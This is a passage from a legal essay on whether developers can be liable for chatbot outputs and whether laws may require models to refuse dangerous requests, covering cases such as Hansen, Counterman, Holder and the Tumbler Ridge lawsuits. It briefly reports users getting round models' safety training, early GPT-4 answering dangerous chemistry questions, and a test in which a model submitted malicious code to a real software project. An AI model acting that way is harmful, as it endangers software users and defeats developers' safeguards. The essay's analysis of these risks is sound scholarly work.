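Applying *Cox* to crimes would be an inference, and there are good reasons for caution. The Court was interpreting copyright doctrine, whereas Congress can set a lower standard in a criminal statute, as it did in the knowledge clause of § 842(p). Cox also carried data it hadn't written. And the ruling partly addresses the weak point in the training example, because a court could reason from *Cox* that a company that trains a model specifically for break-ins intended that use, even without proof that it knew any one customer's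 plans.

### Intent, recklessness and imminence

The First Amendment sets its own minimum for the speaker's mental state, which depends on the kind of speech. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the defendant had taken nearly $2 million from noncitizens by falsely telling them they could become citizens through "adult adoption". A jury convicted him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing noncitizens to enter or stay in the country illegally. Read literally, that law could apply to someone who tells an undocumented relative that she hopes he will stay. The Court upheld the law by reading it to cover only people who purposefully solicit or facilitate specific acts they know are illegal.

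*Hansen* supports both sides of the argument about AI. The Court included facilitation as well as solicitation, so speech that helps with a crime can lose protection even if it doesn't request one. But the speaker must help on purpose. Henderson and colleagues imagine immigrants who rely on false advice from ChatGPT and overstay their visas, as some of Hansen's victims did. They think OpenAI is unlikely to be liable unless it set out to mislead the immigrants.

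Four days after *Hansen*, the Court accepted a lower standard for threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. The state had convicted him without proving that he understood how threatening the messages were. The Court required proof of at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. Kagan explained that incitement requires proof of intent because it is so close to political protest, and that threats are further from protest.

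A state could argue that instructions for making nerve gas are even further from political protest than threats are, so recklessness should be enough for them too. No court has accepted that argument, but it would expose developers to far more liability than the intent standard does. Developers test whether a model will give dangerous answers before they release it. OpenAI's testers found that early versions of GPT-4 would answer questions about making a dangerous chemical at home. A company that released a model with that flaw unfixed would struggle to deny that it knew of the risk. But *Counterman* concerned threats, which frighten their targets directly, while instructions do harm only if someone else uses them. In *Hansen*, the closer precedent, the Court required purpose.

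Developers would have even more protection if courts applied the incitement test, because it requires the lawbreaking to be imminent. In *Brandenburg*, the Court used that test to reverse the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally about possible revenge against the government. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), police were clearing a street during an antiwar demonstration when a protester said the crowd would take the street later. The Court threw out his conviction because, at worst, his words urged illegal action at some indefinite future time. Building a weapon can take months, so lawbreaking that relies on a chatbot's instructions would rarely be imminent enough for the instructions to count as incitement.

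The law professor Ronald Krotoszynski objects in his 2026 essay *Gitlow Revisited*, excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, that prosecutors can avoid the imminence requirement by choosing another charge. His example is King Henry II, who in 1170 asked whether no one would rid him of a "turbulent priest". An incitement charge might fail today because Henry was in France and four of his barons killed Thomas Becket in England days later. A solicitation charge probably would not fail, because the Court said in *Williams* that proposing a crime has no First Amendment protection, and *Hansen* reinforced the point. Krotoszynski worries that neither opinion distinguishes hiring a hitman from urging a crowd to leave water in the desert for migrants who cross the border illegally. He would require the government to prove, for every speech-based crime, that the words caused serious harm or were highly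 likely to.

He is right that the choice of charge can remove the imminence requirement, but it does not remove the mental-state requirement. Solicitation requires an intent that the crime take place, and conspiracy requires an agreement. A developer that sells a general chatbot normally has no such intent and has made no such agreement. This suggests that the change of charge would help prosecutors mainly against users and against companies that seek out criminal customers. Krotoszynski's harm test would protect a developer whose model gave instructions that nobody was likely to use, but it would add little protection after a killing.

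### What a flagged account proves

Developers now monitor chats, so they may know much more than the gun makers did. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it uses automated tools and human investigators to find misuse related to violence. In June 2025 they identified an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, the teenager who carried out the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

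*OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". According to the complaints, company leaders deactivated the account but overruled a safety team that wanted to tell the police. The Standard reported that OpenAI says it saw no "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". The account's user later opened another account.

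The flag alone probably did not give OpenAI knowledge of a particular crime, though no court has decided the question. An automated flag is a program's estimate that some messages fit a pattern. The program, like the chatbot, has no state of mind, so no one knows anything until a person reads the messages. Here people did read them, and they disagreed. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn on the job, so plaintiffs could rely on the safety team's view and not just the leaders' decision. But they would still need evidence that the messages revealed an actual plan and not only a preoccupation with violence.

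How much detail the plan must contain depends on the law. The text of the knowledge clause in § 842(p), for example, doesn't require the teacher to know the target or the date. That could matter for Van Rootselaar's chats. On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of most of them but withheld those about weapons and explosives. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the plaintiffs had asked for redactions that included "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. Corley's order did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

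The order of events would matter as much as the content, since the staff's warnings can matter only for help given after them. Closing the first account ended the help there. For advice given through the second account, a plaintiff would have to show that someone at OpenAI had recognized the user or read the new messages and let the model continue. Otherwise the model provided the help without anyone at OpenAI knowing what it was for.

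Under *Taamneh*, the decision not to call the police is not aiding and abetting unless the company had a duty to act. The province and the survivors allege negligence, which requires a duty of care but no knowledge of a particular crime. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in a suit over the Florida State shooting, where it says that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

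Future flags may be stronger evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI said that under its changed practices it would have referred Van Rootselaar's messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). If reviewers decide that a user is dangerous enough to report, the company will find it hard to claim ignorance about any help it gives that user afterwards. But if the company reports the user and cuts off access, that is good evidence that it did not want the crime to happen.

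Developers therefore have an incentive not to monitor their models. Henderson and colleagues warned that developers might avoid liability by not asking what their models say. The doctrine of willful blindness limits this strategy, because it treats a defendant as knowing a fact if he believes it is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A company that told its reviewers to stop reading a suspicious account could fall under that rule. It is less clear that the rule would cover a company that had never built a monitoring system, because the company might have no belief about any particular user.

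### One request in three versions

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose that someone wants help getting into a hospital's computer network. The answers below are inferences from the cases, not holdings.

| Version | Separate crime | Who has the mental state | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks how intruders usually get into hospital networks and gives no reason. | None, unless someone plans or commits a break-in | The user, if he means to break in | The user, for his own crime |
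| A user names a hospital, says he will lock its files for ransom on Friday and asks for code. Monitoring software flags the chat. | The planned break-in and extortion | The user, and perhaps an employee who reads the chat and lets the help continue | The user, and possibly that employee and the developer for later help |
| A company trains a model for break-ins and sells it to known intruders. | The buyers' break-ins, or an agreement to commit them | The buyers and the people at the company who chose to serve them | The buyers, the company and those people |

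In the first version, a later break-in would not change the developer's position. The developer gave the same general answer that a student or hospital administrator would get and had no reason to connect it with a crime. A state that banned such answers could not rely on the exception merely because one reader turned out to be a thief.

The second version is harder. If the model sends the code within seconds and an employee sees the flag on Monday, the developer learned of the plan too late to have knowingly helped. If the employee sees it on Wednesday and leaves the account open, and the model then fixes the user's code, the case looks more like Freeman's help to Prather. Prosecutors still could not use § 842(p), which does not mention hacking. They would have to rely on the general law of aiding and abetting and ask a jury to infer from the continued help that the employee wanted the crime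 to succeed. The developer could answer that an overworked reviewer made a mistake. The code would also need the "close causal connection" to the break-in that the Court described in *Chiles*.

The company in the third version resembles Paladin, except that it knows some of its customers are criminals. Its training choices, advertising and sales records could all show purpose, and it would not need to know which hospital a buyer meant to target. If it had built on another company's freely available model, that other company would not share its purpose merely by having published the model. A security firm could sell hospitals almost identical software for testing their own defenses. If one of its customers secretly used the software for a robbery, the firm would be in the same position as the developer in the first version.

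## Whether the law may require models to refuse dangerous requests

Prosecutions and lawsuits come after a model has helped someone. A legislature might prefer to prevent the help by requiring developers to build models that refuse every request for dangerous information, such as a nerve-agent recipe. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib described what such a law would involve. Lawmakers can't simply prescribe safe code, because a model learns its rules during training and nobody can read them. Regulators would have to test the model's outputs and penalize bad results, with anything from liability for each bad answer to a ban on releasing the model. Salib wants a margin of error because users keep finding prompts that get around a model's safety training. A model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison might fail the test, because someone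 could probably get it to explain how to make VX, a nerve agent that is much deadlier.

The *Giboney* exception offers little support for a law requiring models to refuse dangerous requests. When a tester asks an unreleased model about tear gas, nobody has committed a crime or plans to. The Court in *Chiles* required a close causal connection to separately unlawful conduct, and a legislature can't create that conduct by outlawing the answer itself, an argument Volokh objects to as circular. Neither Gorsuch nor Volokh was writing about AI, so applying their principles to refusal laws is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

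A law can be constitutional even if it restricts speech before a crime occurs. The injunction in *Giboney* stopped a felony before it happened, and *Williams* lets the government punish an offer of child pornography that doesn't exist. In both cases, though, somebody was trying to bring about a particular crime. A law that required models to stop helping once a user had announced a criminal plan would therefore be easier to defend than one that banned a subject for everybody. Penalizing the developer would still raise the question of what anyone at the company knew. The narrower law would also be easy to evade, because a user planning a poisoning could claim to be writing a novel.

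If outputs are speech, the broader kind of ban may also be a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) raise this problem in *Intentionally Unintentional*, using the example of a rule that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb or write malware. They avoid it by denying that outputs are speech. Salib avoids it by arguing that, even if outputs are speech, they are not the speech of anyone with First Amendment rights.

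### The argument that nobody with rights is speaking

Salib takes this route partly because he expects little from the existing exceptions. The incitement test would be hard for a safety law to meet, because a model can produce a dangerous answer that no human intended, and the law has to apply long before any harm is imminent. The exceptions for threats and defamation also have mental-state rules, and he calls it "a myth that low value speech is easy to regulate". A ban limited to the very worst outputs, such as instructions for VX, might survive strict scrutiny, but he doubts that the margin of error would.

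His own argument is that the First Amendment protects communication by someone who has First Amendment rights, and that there is no such person behind a chatbot's answer. A video-game designer uses software to tell a story she has chosen, whereas a chatbot's developer wants it to be able to say almost anything, including things the developer has never considered or would reject. Users ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. The model has no constitutional rights, whether or not it can really speak, and a company's speech rights come only from the people in it.

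Salib thinks the First Amendment still limits what the government can do, because it gives some protection to people's interests in hearing speakers who lack rights of their own and in using tools that help them speak. On listening, he relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Court let the government keep a Belgian Marxist out of the country although American academics wanted to hear him. On tools, he relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court upheld a zoning law for adult cinemas because the city was concerned about crime around the cinemas, not the films themselves. He argues that a safety law would likewise aim to prevent mass death, whatever ideas the outputs contained.

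Both precedents give Salib's argument less support than it needs. *Kleindienst* rested on Congress's power over immigration, which a state regulating chatbots cannot rely on. Its test was also lenient enough to let the government exclude a man for his politics, so it probably would not stop officials from forbidding chatbots to defend communism. *Renton* fits better, but the city had only confined the cinemas to one part of town, while a refusal law would remove an answer from every model it covered. Salib responds that people could still use every other tool for speaking, and could use the same models for almost everything else.

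Atkinson and colleagues, two of whom are AI researchers, reach a similar conclusion from the model's lack of intention. They describe a model as a mathematical function that predicts which words are likely to come next, and they argue that it means nothing by them. In their view, words that no speaker means are not speech, so users generally cannot claim a right to receive them. They limit the argument to large general-purpose models and accept that an output may be speech if the developer directs the model to produce a particular message, though adding an insignificant filter would not be enough. This exception could cover more outputs as developers shape their models' opinions more deliberately.

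### *Garcia* and the replies

The first judge to face the question of whether the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind most chatbots, is speech left it open. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She wrote that "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reproduces her criticism of the company's lawyers: "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

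Conway did not hold that outputs are unprotected. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, she wanted to know how a chatbot resembles protected media such as video games, in which people speak to players through characters. The Free Speech Center reported that she also let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", which is odd if the output may not be speech. The case settled in January 2026 without a definitive answer.

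Free-speech groups wanted a higher court to review the case. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE called for immediate review because early rulings on a new technology can have lasting effects. The digital-rights group EFF argued that judges who picture a chatbot as a talking robot may overlook developers' and users' choices.

Scholars had made that point before the case began. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), one of the essays Salib was answering, Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept that AI programs have no constitutional rights but argue that the people who create and use them do. In their view, a developer may be speaking through its model, and users have a right to read what the model produces and use it to compose their own speech.

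Barthold (2026) develops both halves of this argument in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. On readers' rights, he cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. *Lamont* is a serious obstacle to the view that a reader's rights depend on the writer's. It is a weaker answer to Atkinson and colleagues, because humans wrote the propaganda and meant what they said.

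Barthold's argument about developers' rights relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court treated a social media company's selection of posts as protected editing. Developers also make selections when they choose training data and decide what a model should refuse, including requests for hacking instructions and illegal weapons. When Google's Gemini model produced pictures of Black Nazis in 2024, people blamed Google for the model's opinions, and Google changed the model.

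The editorial argument can hurt developers in later lawsuits, because the more firmly a company claims its model's answers as its own expression, the harder it will be for the company to say it never meant them. Eric Goldman's blog suggests that Character Technologies may have relied on its users' rights instead so that it could avoid saying whether it was a publisher.

Relying on readers' rights avoids that problem but proves less than Barthold thinks. He cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. The Court reasoned that if sellers were liable for every book on their shelves, they would stock fewer lawful ones and the public would lose access to them. But the decision did not give anyone a right to buy obscene books. A refusal law is open to the same objection if it leads models to withhold lawful information,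 but readers have no right to receive a recipe that falls within a First Amendment exception.

Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that many chatbot answers qualify as speech because courts have never required a human author and already protect recipes and instruction manuals. But he accepts that governments may regulate these answers if courts apply the usual First Amendment tests. Courts seem most likely to take this approach, because it doesn't require them to explain why an English sentence is not speech. Under those tests, a law requiring models to refuse dangerous requests could survive if it were carefully drafted and supported by good evidence.

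### Code and action

The case for protection is weaker when the output is a program that a computer will run. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided in February 2026, the Third Circuit considered a state law that makes it a crime to give files for 3D-printing guns to unlicensed people in New Jersey. The company argued that all code is speech. Krause (2026), writing for the court, answered that "purely functional code" is outside the First Amendment and that a challenger must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Under the opinion, courts should consider the type of code, its purpose, how people use it, what it communicates, and who is addressing whom. Defense Distributed lost because it said little except that its files had technical, artistic and political value, and it declined a chance to add detail.

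Krause drew on an older Ninth Circuit decision that distinguished aeronautical charts, which are tools like a compass, from a book about mushrooms, which is "pure thought and expression". By that comparison, a chatbot's explanation of how ransomware spreads is like the mushroom book, and working ransomware is more like the chart. Krause also wrote that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. Courts would thus be more likely to uphold a law requiring models to refuse to write working malware than one requiring them to refuse to discuss it.

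Even so, her test would protect some working code. Security researchers share attack code to show one another that a flaw is real, and that use communicates something. A state might also try to extend the chart comparison to laboratory protocols, since people follow both step by step, but people follow cookbooks the same way, and recipes are protected.

Krause disagreed with the Sixth Circuit, which held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, the human-readable form of a program, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026. That was the latest entry on the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the justices had not yet said whether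 they would hear the case.

In FIRE's view, a model that acts as an agent and itself breaks into a computer system raises ordinary questions of liability for conduct.

### Conceding that outputs are protected speech

A legislature could instead accept that outputs are protected speech and try to satisfy strict scrutiny. Its best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a federal law against giving "material support," including training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the State Department has designated as terrorist organizations. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach one of those groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. The government said the law regulated conduct. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed, because the plaintiffs wanted to support the group by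 speaking, and whether they broke the law depended on what they said.

The Court still upheld the law as applied to the plaintiffs, 6–3. Roberts applied a test stricter than intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. Later opinions count *Holder* among the rare cases in which a speech restriction survived strict scrutiny. Nobody doubted that fighting terrorism was a compelling interest. The harder question was whether teaching peaceful advocacy contributed to terrorism. Roberts deferred to Congress and the State Department, which had concluded that any help frees a group's resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate. He also stressed that the law left much speech alone, since people could still praise the group or campaign for its cause if they did not act under its direction or in coordination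 with it.

The law upheld in *Holder* went further than a refusal law would in one respect, because it forbade advice that was harmless in itself. It also applied to speakers who intended no violence, which was Justice Stephen Breyer's main objection in dissent. But it covered only people who knowingly helped an organization on a public list. A refusal law would affect millions of users, nearly all of whom have no connection with terrorism, so it would have to restrict a much narrower range of information. Salib cites *Holder* to support a similar rule, which would let people learn chemistry from a model but forbid material assistance in making especially dangerous compounds.

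Congress would have a better chance than a state of defending such a requirement. In *Holder*, Roberts deferred to the federal government on national security and foreign affairs, and a state legislature would have a weaker claim to that deference. Some state bills are also much vaguer than the law in *Holder*. Barthold describes a Michigan bill under which chatbots used by minors must not be "foreseeably capable" of encouraging them to take part in illegal activity. He asks why a model shouldn't help a teenager weigh the costs and benefits of civil disobedience. That objection would be hard to answer, but it wouldn't apply to a ban on providing synthesis routes for listed nerve agents.

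### What the evidence shows so far

Even a narrow law needs proof of harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies did not show that the games caused aggression. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy, but it also requires harms that are "real, not merely conjectural", a phrase Atkinson and colleagues quote from an earlier case. So the government would need evidence of harm whether or not Salib is right about speech. The most useful evidence would show that a model gives criminals help they could not easily get elsewhere, and that making it refuse reduces that help.

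The best experiment so far on biology does not favor the government. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A challenger to the law would lead its brief with that result. It is weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable, and it doesn't measure how much a model might help someone with laboratory training. A trial of this size could also miss a modest effect, which would matter a great deal if it led to an epidemic.

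Newer but less direct evidence points the other way. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but he doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump. A company may treat a model as dangerous out of caution, so a court would want to see the test results behind the decision. Congress could reasonably rely on those results if the court gave it the deference that Roberts gave it in *Holder*.

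The evidence on hacking is stronger. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July test with its cyber safeguards off. The institute says no harm resulted.

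The government has better evidence for hacking than for biological weapons, but a law requiring models to refuse hacking requests would be harder to tailor. Much attack code has lawful uses that a ban would also block, and few attacks would meet Volokh's condition of extraordinarily severe harm.

Salib's margin of error would need its own evidence. A regulator could test whether models that explain rat poison are easier to trick into explaining VX. If they are, the wider ban begins to look necessary; otherwise, it only suppresses information about rat poison.

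A challenger would also point to less restrictive methods that developers already use. Anthropic gave its restricted model to organizations that would use it to secure their software. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A law could copy the first method and let vetted researchers make requests that others may not, which would spare more lawful work than a flat ban. But if officials chose who could make those requests, the law would look like a licensing system for speech, which courts treat as a prior restraint.
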